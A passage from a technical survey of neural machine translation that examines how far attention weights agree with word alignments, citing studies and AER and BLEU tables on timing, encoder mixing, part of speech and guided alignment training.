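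The coverage component in that paper feeds its record of past attention back into the scoring network. Two human judges found that the model left 25.0 percent of source words untranslated without the component and 16.7 percent with the best version of it. Tu and colleagues later added a different component, a context gate, to the same baseline. At each step, the gate controls how much the decoder relies on the source sentence and how much on the words it has already produced. The BLEU scores below are averages over three test sets.

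| Model | BLEU | AER (%) | SAER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 model | 28.32 | 54.67 | 67.00 |
| With coverage | 30.14 | 50.50 | 64.25 |
| With context gate | 30.61 | 55.52 | 67.43 |
| With both | 31.73 | 49.40 | 63.80 |

Coverage improved both translation and alignment. The context gate improved translation more, by 2.3 points, but made alignment slightly worse. The gate changes how the decoder uses the context vector and doesn't change the scoring network, so translation could improve here without attention moving closer to the human links. Even with both components, AER was nearly 20 points higher than that of conventional aligners.

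Chinese–English is also a hard pair for statistical aligners. *Contrastive Unsupervised Word Alignment with Non-Local Features* (2014) reports an alignment error rate (AER) of 6.36 percent on French–English and 21.92 percent on Chinese–English for GIZA++, and 5.34 and 21.67 percent for the Berkeley aligner. Any method can therefore be expected to make more errors on Chinese–English. But attention also trailed the aligners by more on Chinese–English (22 to 25 points) than on English–German (2 to 7 points).

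### Six directions compared with fast_align

Koehn and Knowles covered more languages in 2017 by not using human-made alignment links. They listed word alignment among six open problems for neural translation because other researchers had started to treat attention as an alignment, for example to combine a model's predictions with those of a dictionary. They doubted that attention was suited to this use.

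Koehn and Knowles used recurrent models with attention that the University of Edinburgh had built for WMT16, the 2016 round of an annual translation competition. The models translated between English and German, Czech and Russian, in both directions, and split rare words into pieces. Koehn and Knowles trained fast_align on the same parallel text as the models, then used it to align the models' own translations with the source sentences. The table shows the match and probability mass scores for each language, into and out of English.

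| Language | Match into English (%) | Match from English (%) | Mass into English (%) | Mass from English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 78.0 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 59.7 |
| Russian | 72.5 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| German | 14.9 | 77.2 | 16.0 | 63.2 |

In five of the six directions, the source word with the highest attention weight agreed with fast_align for about three-quarters of words. Even in these directions, more than a third of the attention went to source words outside the fast_align alignment. In an English–German example from Koehn and Knowles, the two methods agree well on most words, but both have trouble aligning *have been*, which German renders with the single word *sind*.

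In the German–English example sentence, by contrast, every link appears to be off by one position. The heatmap has the usual bright path across the grid, but the path runs beside fast_align's links instead of through them. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation, and pointed out that translation quality was high in both directions. Elsewhere in the paper, a German–English model with Edinburgh's training settings scores 34.5 BLEU, the same as the phrase-based system they compared it with.

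If the shift is consistent, the weights can still contain the alignment despite the score of 14.9 percent, because anyone who knew about the shift could move every row back by one position and recover the links. Koehn and Knowles did not report a score for a corrected grid, so one example sentence is the main evidence that the shift accounts for most of the 62-point difference from English–German. Later work treats "off-by-one" errors as a known problem. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) calls them hard to explain and suggests that information moves into neighbouring encoder states. Another possible cause is that the decoder computes its weights before it has chosen the next word. Two years before Koehn and Knowles, Luong and colleagues had in effect corrected for a shift by assigning some of their rows to the word just read.

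The reference alignments, which come from fast_align, also contain errors. On the 508 RWTH pairs, Ding and colleagues list an AER for fast_align of 28.4 percent from German into English and 32.0 percent in the other direction. It probably does better on a model's own output, which is more literal, but some of its links will still be wrong. At those words, attention that found the correct link would count as a mismatch, and attention that made the same mistake would count as a match. A match of 77 percent therefore does not mean that attention is 77 percent accurate. Errors in fast_align cannot explain the German–English result, however, because the same program produced a match of 77.2 percent from English into German.

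Koehn and Knowles concluded that the German–English case was drastic but an outlier. They said they had also seen divergence this large under other data conditions, but did not say how often or for which languages. One such case in six, plus an unknown number of others, was not enough to determine how common the problem was.

### Differences between language pairs and between models

In these studies, attention matched the human links more closely for German than for Chinese, but the studies also differ in their models, training data, treatment of rare words and reference links. Later measurements do not support a simple ranking of language pairs.

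In 2019, Ding and colleagues used the same procedure to test a recurrent model on three language pairs. Their test data included the 508 sentence pairs that Luong and colleagues had used. The table gives AER in percent under forced decoding.

| Direction | Attention | fast_align | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 42.8 | 28.4 | 21.0 |
| English–German | 47.5 | 32.0 | 23.1 |
| French–English | 38.0 | 15.9 | 9.8 |
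| English–French | 33.7 | 16.4 | 8.0 |
| Romanian–English | 47.1 | 33.8 | 28.7 |
| English–Romanian | 47.0 | 35.5 | 32.2 |

Luong and colleagues' model had come within a few points of a statistical aligner on English–German, but attention in Ding and colleagues' model was 15.5 points behind fast_align and more than 24 behind GIZA++. The later model used subwords and was trained on 1.9 million sentence pairs instead of 4.5 million, and either difference could explain the larger gap. Attention had its lowest error rates on French, the language of the original heatmaps, but it also trailed the aligners by the most there. The French heatmaps looked convincing partly because French and English are easy to align.

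The gap between German–English and Chinese–English can also disappear. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* reports an AER of 43 percent for a Transformer on both the RWTH pairs and 900 Chinese–English pairs. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones because it is based on the best of six attention layers, with links combined from both directions of the grid.

The early measurements therefore support a claim of partial agreement, and only for a particular model and language pair. They don't show which words account for the disagreement, which Ghader and Monz examined later in 2017 by comparing parts of speech. They also give a practical reason to check each model before relying on its attention weights. If someone had used the weights of Edinburgh's English–German model to trace output words back to the source, the results would have matched fast_align's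 about three times in four. With the German–English model, they would have matched about one time in seven, and the quality of the translations would not have revealed the problem.

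## Attention is computed before the target word is known

One reason for the disagreement is that a statistical aligner looks for links between two complete sentences, while a decoder has to compute its attention weights before it chooses the next word, because it uses them to make that choice. When it computes the row of attention weights for *saw* in *we saw it*, it has the German sentence and at most the English word *we*, so the row would be the same if the next word turned out to be *have*.

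### Guessing what to translate next

Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016) argued in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention* that attention therefore does a different job from an aligner. Attention picks out the source words to translate next, before the decoder has translated them. Statistical translation systems used a reordering model for this, which learned from links that an aligner had already found. So comparing attention with GIZA++ means comparing a prediction made before the target word is known with links inferred from a sentence and its finished translation.

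In one of their Chinese–English examples, the model gave its highest weight for *following* to the name *Pinochet* instead of the Chinese word for *follow*, and its highest weight for the English full stop to the Chinese word for *in*. GIZA++ linked both correctly. A full stop is easy to align once it is known, but the decoder computed its weights before generating it. Over the whole test set, the model's alignment error rate was 50.6 percent, compared with 30.6 percent for GIZA++. This gap is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because the two systems differ in many ways besides timing.

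The 2014 model is at a further disadvantage because its scoring network uses the decoder state sᵢ₋₁, which the decoder computed before it generated the previous word. The weights for *saw* therefore do not depend on whether the decoder generated *we* or *I* one step earlier. Liu and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and the implementation they built on adds the previous word to the scoring network's inputs. Luong and colleagues' models that compare states also use the previous word, because they update the decoder state before computing the weights.

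When the attention weights depend on the previous target word, that word can also make them less accurate. In *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016) worked on product titles, which are full of brand names and numbers. They observed that attention was sometimes wrong, especially in long sentences and in those with many unknown words or placeholders. The decoder receives the same placeholder whatever it stands for, so the placeholder gives little indication of what should come next. The next row of weights becomes less reliable, the decoder may choose a wrong word, and that word then feeds into the following step. This is compatible with the success of attention in replacing unknown words, because attention may find an unknown source word easily and still be wrong at the next step.

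### Before and after the word

Bayes' rule shows how much the missing word matters. Suppose that a model does treat the alignment as a latent variable, so that each target word comes from exactly one source position. The attention weight αⱼ is then a prior, the probability of position j before the word is known. Let P(word | j) be the probability of the word if it comes from position j. The posterior, the probability of position j once the word is known, is

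P(j | word) = αⱼ P(word | j) / Σₖ αₖ P(word | k)

The table applies this to the row for *saw*. The likelihoods are invented but reasonable, because *gesehen* often produces *saw*, *haben* rarely does, and the two pronouns almost never do. The last two columns start from the same weights but show the case where the next word is *have*, as in *we have seen it*.

| Source word | Weight (prior) | Likelihood of *saw* | Posterior for *saw* | Likelihood of *have* | Posterior for *have* |
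|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wir | 0.05 | 0.001 | <0.001 | 0.001 | <0.001 |
| haben | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.40 | 0.977 |
| es | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| gesehen | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.963 | 0.01 | 0.022 |

Once the word is known to be *saw*, the weight on *gesehen* rises from 0.40 to about 0.96. If the word is *have*, that weight falls almost to zero. The highest-weight rule links both words to *haben*, which is right for *have* but misses the sure link for *saw*. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* that if two translations of a sentence diverge at a step where their next words align to different source words, a single row of weights computed before that step cannot be right for both.

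On this view, a row split between *haben* and *gesehen* is no defect. If one takes the posterior for every word the decoder could write next and averages these posteriors by the words' probabilities, the result is the prior again:

Σ P(word) P(j | word) = αⱼ

When *have* and *saw* are both likely, the model has to divide its weights, and even a perfectly trained latent-alignment model would sometimes put its highest weight on the wrong word. These errors should be more common where the next word is hard to predict, and under forced decoding, because the reference can continue with a word to which the model gave a low probability. Ding and colleagues found a higher AER under forced decoding, which fits this, although their two figures used different reference links.

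The rows of IBM Model 1 are posteriors under a flat prior, so they depend only on the likelihoods, although they look like attention weights. With the likelihoods above, Model 1 would give *gesehen* a posterior of 0.30 / 0.312, or 0.96.

### Averaging before predicting

Ordinary soft attention doesn't define the likelihoods in this calculation, such as P(*saw* | *gesehen*), because it averages over source positions before it predicts. In *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018) write this as f(E[z]), and write averaging after prediction as E[f(z)], where z is the source position, f is the prediction and E is the average under the attention weights.

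Soft attention and a latent-alignment model can give very different predictions. Suppose that *haben* and *gesehen* each have a weight of 0.5 and that the only possible next words are *have*, *saw* and *did*. The state for *haben* gives these words scores of 4, 0 and 3, and the state for *gesehen* gives them 0, 4 and 3. A latent-alignment model turns each set of scores into probabilities and then averages the probabilities, which gives *have* and *saw* 0.37 each and *did* 0.27. Soft attention averages the states instead. If the scores are a linear function of the state, this averages them to 2, 2 and 3, and *did* becomes the most probable word at 0.58, though neither state alone gives it the highest score.

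A latent-alignment model needs one prediction per source position for every output word, but its posterior is well defined. Deng and colleagues compared soft attention with two such models on a fairly small German–English dataset. One summed over all positions exactly. The other, which they call variational attention, used a second network during training that took both complete sentences as input and estimated the posterior. Training moved the prior, the weights computed before the output word is known, closer to this estimate. In the table, lower perplexity means the model gives the reference words higher probability, and entropy is that of the prior.

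| Model | Perplexity | BLEU | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 7.17 | 32.77 | 1.24 |
| Latent alignment, exact sum | 6.34 | 33.29 | 0.82 |
| Latent alignment, variational | 6.08 | 33.68 | 0.54 |

The latent models translated slightly better and had more concentrated weights. The posterior also corrected the prior's alignments for *actually* and *violent*, though this evidence comes from one example sentence rather than a test set.

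Deng and colleagues also had a model trained with soft attention predict from each of its few highest-weight positions separately at test time, then averaged the predictions. Performance dropped only a little, which they saw as a possible sign that soft attention approximates a latent alignment. If so, the calculation for *saw* also applies roughly to ordinary attention.

Shankar, Garg and Sarawagi (2018), in *Surprisingly Easy Hard-Attention for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, reduced the computation needed to treat position and word jointly by using a beam, which keeps only the most promising candidates. Their method improved BLEU on five translation tasks. The recurrent models in Shankar and Sarawagi (2019), *Posterior Attention Models for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, predict the word from each position before averaging. They also pass the posterior to the next decoding step, so that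 the decoder continues from where the chosen word probably came from. These models had better BLEU and alignment accuracy than existing attention models. Because they made both changes at once, the result does not show how much of the improvement in alignment is due to the posterior.

### Giving the scoring network the target word

A more direct test is to supply the missing word and see whether the alignment improves. Peter, Nix and Ney (2017), in *Generating Alignments using Target Foresight in Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*, did this with the 2014 model. They added a term to its scoring function:

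eᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ + V yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the vector for the word the decoder is about to predict, which is available when the reference translation is given. Using yᵢ to compute attention is called target foresight.

At first, the network produced no usable alignments. It was being trained to predict yᵢ but now also received yᵢ as input, so it learned to encode the word in the pattern of attention weights and recover it at the output. The weights had no meaningful relation to the correct links, and adding noise to them did not help. Attention weights can evidently carry information unrelated to the source words they fall on, at least when training rewards it.

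Peter and colleagues found two remedies that worked. The first was to freeze the encoder and decoder of a finished model and train only the attention layer for another 2,000 steps, so the decoder could not learn to use such a code. The second was guided alignment training, which penalises weights that depart from a supplied alignment. The table gives AER in percent on 504 German–English sentence pairs, with links merged from both directions.

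| Training | Without the target word | With the target word |
|---|---|---|
| For translation only | 38.1 | 33.9 (encoder and decoder frozen) |
| With guided alignment | 29.8 | 19.0 |

Access to the target word lowered AER by 4.2 points in the first row and 10.8 in the second. Without guidance, it closed only about a quarter of the gap to GIZA++, which had an AER of 21.0 percent. The short training of a frozen model may understate the word's value, but access to it seems to help much more when training also rewards alignment. With both the word and guidance, attention beat GIZA++, even though only GIZA++ had the test sentences in its training data.

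Li, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *Target Foresight Based Attention for Neural Machine Translation* that none of this helps a decoder during translation, because the target word is not yet known when the decoder needs the attention weights. Their model instead predicts the word's part of speech and uses that prediction as an input to attention.

Chatterjee, Sarawagi and Jyothi (2022), in *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding*, ran a cleaner comparison, though on a Transformer. They froze a trained translation model and added a small attention module that had no influence on the translation, so it could not leak the target word to the model. They trained the module on automatically produced alignment links, once with the target word among its inputs and once without. Including the word lowered AER from 23.4 to 15.5 percent on German–English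 and from 25.8 to 19.5 percent on English–German. AER fell by 4.0 to 11.5 points across all ten translation directions they tested, which included Hindi and Japanese.

The Transformer's own attention had AERs of 32.4 and 40.0 percent in the two German directions. Training a module to align without the target word lowered these by 9.0 and 14.2 points, and giving it that word lowered them by another 7.9 and 6.3. The split might be different if the steps came in another order, but timing clearly accounts for a substantial part of the error, though not all of it.

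### Reading the weights one step later

Chen, Liu and colleagues found a way to use the target word without retraining the model. Their method, Shift-Att, assigns each row of attention weights to the word the decoder has just read, as Luong and colleagues had done for some of their models. The decoder computes that row after choosing the word, so the weights can depend on the word.

The Transformer decoder here is a stack of six layers, each with its own attention to the source. Chen, Liu and colleagues used layer 5 for the usual reading, because earlier work had found it best for that purpose, and layer 3 for the shifted reading. The table gives AER in percent for each direction separately.

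| Direction | Usual reading, layer 5 | One step later, layer 3 | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 33.3 | 20.9 | 18.8 |
| English–German | 36.5 | 25.7 | 19.6 |
| French–English | 27.5 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
| English–French | 23.6 | 16.1 | 7.2 |
| Romanian–English | 33.6 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| English–Romanian | 35.1 | 26.0 | 28.7 |
| Chinese–English | 36.9 | 28.1 | 19.6 |
| English–Chinese | 40.3 | 27.3 | 23.3 |

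These are large improvements for weights the model already had. But the layer changes along with the timing, and the choice of layer strongly affects AER. Applying the shifted reading to layer 5 on German–English raises AER from 33.3 to 80.5 percent. When Chen, Liu and colleagues averaged the weights over all six layers, the shift made German–English worse (40.9 to 54.7) and English–German better (50.8 to 46.2).

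Although the word just read is available at every layer, only the lower layers attend to its source, while the higher ones attend to the source of the next word. An experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues suggests why. They trained small networks to recover words from the decoder's states. The networks identified the word just read more than 98 percent of the time at every layer, but identified the word about to be predicted 83.5 percent of the time at the best layer. Shift-Att may thus gain partly because the word is known and partly because a lower-layer state mainly represents that word. Chatterjee and colleagues' comparison is better evidence for the first reason because it keeps the layer fixed.

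The method would also be less useful in the original 2014 model, because the weights at step i + 1 come from a state that the decoder computed before it chose word i. Those weights therefore still do not depend on word i.

### Whether timing explains the German–English shift

The idea behind Shift-Att could explain why Koehn and Knowles found every link off by one position in a German–English model. The model's attention may have followed the English word it had just received as input. If so, the attention weights for each English word would be concentrated on the source of the previous English word. If they are instead concentrated on the source of the next English word, this explanation is wrong.

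The AER of 80.5 percent for layer 5 shows that reading a fairly good attention grid one row off destroys nearly all agreement with the reference alignment. Koehn and Knowles saw the same kind of collapse. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' Transformer, layer 4's attention switched during training from aligning with the word just read to aligning with the word about to be predicted, so the architecture does not dictate either pattern.

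This may still explain the result for Edinburgh's recurrent model, though. A Transformer can use some layers for the previous word and others for the next one, whereas the recurrent models described so far compute one set of weights per step. If those weights stay on the source of the previous word, the decoder must get information about the next word from elsewhere, perhaps from what the same encoder state contains about neighbouring words. Timing alone isn't enough, because all six of Edinburgh's models computed their weights before choosing the word, and the other five mostly agreed with fast_align.

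*Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* suggests instead that information about a source word moves into a neighbouring encoder state. The two explanations can predict the same grid where the languages have the same word order, but their predictions differ where the order changes. For *wir haben es gesehen* and *we saw it*, attention that follows the previous English word would put the row for *saw* on *wir* and the row for *it* on *gesehen*. If the information had moved one encoder state to the left, the row for *saw* would fall on *es* and the row for *it* on *haben*. German clauses with the verb at the end would provide many such cases. One could calculate the match score once with the rows moved and once with the columns moved, and see which correction recovers more of fast_align's links.

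## What attention outside the aligned word is spent on

Besides timing, another reason attention and alignment disagree is that alignment links connect words, while attention weights apply to encoder states, each of which also contains information about other words. The decoder may therefore give weight to a position because its state contains information about the rest of the sentence. It may also get information about a word from a neighbouring state and give the word's own position little weight.

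### A source position is not a source word

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, estimated how much of each encoder state comes from the word at its own position. They split each encoder layer's output into one part per input position, treated parts closer to the complete output as larger contributions, and multiplied these contributions across all the layers. In a six-layer German–English Transformer, 41 percent of the final state at a word's position came from that word and 59 percent from the rest of the sentence. In a twelve-layer multilingual model, the word's own share was about 47 percent.

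These figures depend heavily on the method and the model. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used gradients on an encoder-only model and estimated around 10 percent. Even there, a word usually remained the largest single contributor to its own state.

The weights for *saw* in *wir haben es gesehen* show the effect such mixing can have. Suppose each state takes 41 percent from its own word. In the "even mixing" column, the other three words share the remaining 59 percent equally. In the last column, the state at *haben* instead takes 49 percent from *gesehen*, the participle it belongs with, and 5 percent from each pronoun. Multiplying the attention weights by these shares gives each word's part in the context vector.

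| Source word | Attention weight | Share with even mixing | Share if *haben* draws on *gesehen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| wir | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| haben | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| es | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| gesehen | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Mixing evenly makes the four words nearly equal. In the last column, *gesehen* contributes most but *haben* has the highest weight, so the highest-weight rule misses the sure link.

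The evidence for recurrent models is less direct. *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Ghader and Monz, 2019) compares encoder states with word embeddings, the vectors that enter the encoder and are the same for a word in every sentence. For each occurrence of a word, Ghader and Monz listed the ten words with the most similar encoder states and counted how many were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its embedding. In a bidirectional recurrent model, the overlap was 18 percent for English source words and 24 percent for German ones. In a Transformer, it was 37 percent for English and 33 percent for German. The low overlap in the recurrent model shows that recurrent encoding changes a word's vector a great deal. It doesn't measure how much of a state's information the embedding already holds, which is how Ghader and Monz interpret it.

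### Attention by part of speech

If attention outside the aligned word collects useful context, it should differ between kinds of words. Ghader and Monz looked for such differences in 2017, using two recurrent models trained on 4.2 million German–English sentence pairs. One model, like those of Luong and colleagues, used input feeding, which passes information from the previous context vector back to the decoder and so gives it some record of where it attended earlier. The other model had no such record. The table compares the two on the 508 hand-aligned RWTH pairs.

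| System | AER | Attention loss | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without input feeding | 0.60 | 0.46 | 23.85 |
| With input feeding | 0.37 | 0.25 | 27.18 |
| GIZA++, both directions merged | 0.31 | – | – |

Input feeding made attention match the human alignments much more closely and improved translation by more than 3 BLEU points, which could suggest that better-aligned attention produces better translations. To test this, Ghader and Monz sorted the English words by part of speech. On average, 54 percent of the attention went to aligned German words, but the share varied widely between parts of speech.

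| English word being produced | Attention on aligned words (%) |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 73 |
| Nouns | 68 |
| Adjectives | 66 |
| Punctuation | 55 |
| Adverbs | 50 |
| Conjunctions | 50 |
| Verbs | 49 |
| Prepositions | 47 |
| Determiners | 45 |
| Pronouns | 45 |
| Particles (*'s*, *off*, *up*) | 36 |

The attention loss for verbs was almost twice that for nouns. Yet on average, the model gave the correct verb a higher probability than the correct noun. Ghader and Monz also correlated attention loss with prediction loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct word) within each class. The correlation was low for verbs and higher for nouns. They concluded that the model needs to attend to the aligned word when translating a noun, but to other parts of the sentence when translating a verb.

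To see which parts, they ran a parser on the German sentences and added up the attention outside the aligned words by grammatical role. The last column below converts their percentages into shares of all the attention.

| English word | German words outside the alignment | Share of unaligned attention (%) | Share of all attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Adverbs and negation | 16 | 8 |
| Verb | Punctuation | 14 | 7 |
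| Verb | Auxiliaries | 9 | 5 |
| Verb | Subjects | 9 | 5 |
| Verb | Objects | 9 | 5 |
| Verb | Everything else | 43 | 22 |
| Noun | Punctuation | 16 | 5 |
| Noun | Complements of prepositions | 12 | 4 |
| Noun | Adjectives and numbers | 10 | 3 |
| Noun | Determiners | 10 | 3 |
| Noun | Everything else | 52 | 17 |

Some of this could help the model translate a verb. The auxiliary *haben* marks *gesehen* as past, which helps in choosing between *saw* and *see*. The subject determines whether *see* or *sees* is correct, and a negation may require *did not see*. The invented weights for *saw* follow this pattern, falling mainly on the participle and the auxiliary.

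### Whether the extra attention helps

These words could help the model translate verbs, but the low correlation for verbs is only weak evidence that attending to them did. If attention outside the aligned word improved the prediction of verbs, we would expect verbs with more of it to have lower prediction losses, and so a negative correlation. We would expect a correlation near zero if the extra attention made no difference. But a hard verb might also attract more attention to context and still be hard to predict, so the correlation alone cannot establish whether the extra attention helped.

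Verbs could also have a lower prediction loss than nouns for simpler reasons that don't involve attention. The tag set has no separate class for auxiliaries, so the verbs probably include *is*, *have* and *will*, which are frequent and often easy to guess from the preceding English words. Nouns include names and rare technical terms, and these models had a vocabulary of 30,000 whole words, with no subwords for rarer ones.

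Some words depend very little on attention. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports an experiment that put all the attention on the last encoder state at every step. The model still produced 82 percent of the instances of *the* in its original output, 87 percent of *of* and 85 percent of commas. Determiners and prepositions are also among the word classes with the least attention on aligned words in Ghader and Monz's table. Their attention may be spread out because where it falls hardly affects the output.

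Punctuation is the hardest part of the table to explain as useful context. It received the largest listed share for nouns and the second largest for verbs. For conjunctions, it received 28 percent of the unaligned attention, or 14 percent of all attention. A comma can help with *and* or *but* because it marks where a clause ends, but it's much less clear how it would help with a noun.

Attention may go to punctuation when the decoder needs nothing from the source, because the weights have to add up to one. Ferrando and colleagues found support for this in a Transformer. The more attention a decoder layer gave to the marker that ends the source sentence, the more its output depended on the English words already written. They did not test recurrent models like Ghader and Monz's, where punctuation may work differently.

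What a weight on punctuation means also depends on the encoder. Ghader and Monz's encoder read the sentence in one direction only. If such an encoder reads from left to right, its state at the final full stop is computed from the whole sentence, so attention there could retrieve a summary of it. If the encoder reads in reverse, as Luong and colleagues' did, it reaches the full stop first, and its state there contains almost no information about the rest of the sentence.

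The shares should also be compared with what even attention would produce. In a 20-token sentence with two commas and a full stop, even attention would put 15 percent on punctuation, close to the 14 and 16 percent in the table. It would put 5 percent on a one-word subject, so the 9 percent for subjects looks more like a real preference. But auxiliaries, determiners and adjectives often stand close to the verb or noun they belong to, so they could also receive extra attention just because it spilled over onto neighbouring positions. The evidence that attention gathers useful context is therefore stronger for subjects and objects than for unaligned attention as a whole.

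### Ambiguous nouns

Ambiguous words offer a sharper test, because translating them correctly requires context. German *Schlange* can mean *snake* or *line* (of people waiting), and only the rest of the sentence shows which. If attention gathers this context, it should fall less on an ambiguous noun than on other nouns, and more on the words around it. *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2018) tested this prediction on 6,330 German sentences with ambiguous nouns.

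They used fast_align to find the step at which each model translated the noun, and recorded the attention weight on the noun at that step. For the Transformer, they took the highest weight among the eight heads (separate sets of attention weights) in each layer and averaged over the layers. Taking the highest weight raises the Transformer's numbers, so the two rows below are not comparable.

| Model | Ambiguous nouns | All nouns | All words |
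|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Contrary to the prediction, ambiguous nouns received slightly more attention than nouns in general, though the difference of 0.01 in the recurrent model is too small to mean much. Both models translated ambiguous nouns correctly more often when the weight on the noun was higher, and they left many nouns untranslated when it was below 0.3. In one sentence, the recurrent model correctly translated *Stelle* as *job* instead of *spot* with little attention on *Leuten* (*people*), one of the words that show which meaning is intended.

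Tang and colleagues therefore suspected that the encoder had already put the context into the noun's state. *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019) tested this with a small classifier. It took a vector for the German noun and the embedding of a possible translation, and predicted whether that translation was right in the sentence. The table shows its accuracy in percent with different vectors for the noun.

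| Vector for the noun | Recurrent, German–English | Transformer, German–English | Recurrent, German–French | Transformer, German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | 63.1 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| Encoder state | 94.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
| Decoder state | 97.5 | 98.3 | 95.1 | 96.9 |

A word's embedding is the same in every sentence, so a classifier that uses it can at best favour the most frequent sense. The encoder state at the noun's position raised accuracy by 23 to 34 points, and the decoder state added only a few more. Marvin and Koehn (2018) had concluded that encoders do not capture enough context for this task, but they had only 426 examples, while Tang and colleagues had about 40,000 for their classifier.

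A classifier can show that a state contains information, but not that the decoder uses it. The attention weights give some evidence of use, because when most of the attention is on *Stelle*, the decoder has few other sources for the word's meaning besides that state and the English it has already written. Attention can therefore match the alignment perfectly and still leave out source words that influenced the translation. The choice of *job* may depend on *Leuten* through that state, even though a heatmap shows a strong link between *job* and *Stelle* and almost nothing at *Leuten*.

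This is compatible with the results of Ghader and Monz, who had also found concentrated attention for nouns. Every ambiguous word in Tang and colleagues' test was a noun, so the claim about verbs remains open. The encoders also differed. Tang and colleagues' recurrent encoder began with a layer that reads in both directions, so each state could include context from both sides. In Ghader and Monz's one-directional encoder, a state contains nothing about later words, so the decoder has to attend to other positions to get that information. Their model may therefore have needed to spread its attention more than a bidirectional one.

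In a Transformer, both the encoder and the decoder gather context. Tang and colleagues found that the attention weight on ambiguous nouns rose up to the fifth of eight decoder layers and then fell. When the model produced *job*, the last layer also attended to *Leuten* and *garantiert* (*guarantees*).

### Translating from one encoder state at a time

If encoder states contain enough context, a model should be able to translate well without combining several of them. *Neural Hidden Markov Model for Machine Translation* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that has a bidirectional recurrent encoder but no attention. One network predicts how far to jump from the last source position, and another predicts the next word from a single encoder state and the target words so far. The model then averages these word predictions over all source positions, whereas attention averages the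 encoder states before the word is predicted.

| Direction | BLEU, one state per prediction | BLEU, attention |
|---|---|---|
| German–English | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| English–German | 24.6 | 24.7 |
| Chinese–English | 20.2 | 20.2 |

The two models were equally good, although the one without attention had a third fewer parameters (52 million instead of 77 million). Wang and colleagues suggested that an alignment may miss relevant context that attention captures, which could be one reason why replacing attention did not improve translation significantly. But the equal scores are at least as much evidence that this level of quality does not require a context vector that mixes several encoder states, even for verbs. An attention model may still use the mixture once training has made it available. Several source words can also affect each prediction in Wang and colleagues' model, through the sum over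 positions.

### Models without an encoder

The reverse experiment removes context from the source vectors. The encoder-free models in *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* attend directly to word embeddings, each with a position marker added, so a weight on position j is a weight on word j alone.

Removing the encoder lowered translation quality considerably. On Finnish–English, the Transformer dropped from 18.9 to 15.9 BLEU and the recurrent model from 15.9 to 12.5. Restoring one encoder layer to the Transformer recovered 1.7 of the 3 lost points. Without an encoder, the Transformer's attention also had higher entropy in every decoder layer. This is good evidence that attention can gather context when the source vectors contain none, and that it gathers less when an encoder has already added context to them. The encoder-free Transformer still matched the recurrent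 model with an encoder, so gathering context through several layers of attention works fairly well.

Removing the encoder improved AER slightly on German–English and worsened it on Chinese–English, which suggests that mixed encoder states are not the main reason attention agrees poorly with alignments.

| Direction | BLEU with encoder | BLEU without | AER with encoder | AER without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
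| German–English | 32.6 | 29.5 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Chinese–English | 20.9 | 18.5 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

But the experiment changes two things at once. Each weight now refers to a single word, which should increase agreement with the word alignments. Context also has to come through the attention weights, which should reduce agreement. The two effects may largely cancel out, so the small changes in AER do not show that mixing is unimportant.

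Zenkel and colleagues partly avoided this problem by freezing a trained Transformer's encoder and decoder and adding a separate attention layer that had to predict each target word from only that layer's context vector. When this layer attended to word embeddings instead of encoder states, AER was lower on German–English (36.9 percent compared with 39.2) but higher on English–German (41.1 compared with 35.7). Averaging the two vectors gave the lowest AER in both directions, at 31.5 and 34.7 percent respectively. Context can apparently help alignment as well as make it less accurate. One likely reason it helps is that when a word appears twice in a sentence, its identity alone is not enough to determine which occurrence to link.

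Speech models allow a more direct estimate of how much mixing matters. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, blanked out random parts of the audio and measured how much each output word's probabilities changed, then did the same with the encoder states. If mixing in the encoder were the whole problem, attention should match the encoder-state measurements almost perfectly, because it applies to those states. When they switched from the audio measurements to the encoder-state ones, the correlation with attention rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for an English speech recogniser, but only from 0.49 to 0.52 for a model that translates Italian speech into English.

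## Training attention to match alignments

The training objective of the 2014 model contains no term for the attention weights, so it does not directly penalise attention to words outside the alignment. In 2016, three groups added such a term and called the technique supervised attention or guided alignment training. It usually improved both the alignments and the translations. It also changes what a good match means, because a model trained this way may match an alignment simply because training rewarded the match.

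### From hard links to a penalty

Before training, an aligner such as GIZA++ links the words of every sentence pair in the training data. A program then turns the links of each target word into a distribution over the source words. The model trains on the usual translation loss plus a weighted penalty for the distance between its attention weights α and these distributions α̂:

loss = −log P(translation | source) + λ Δ(α, α̂)

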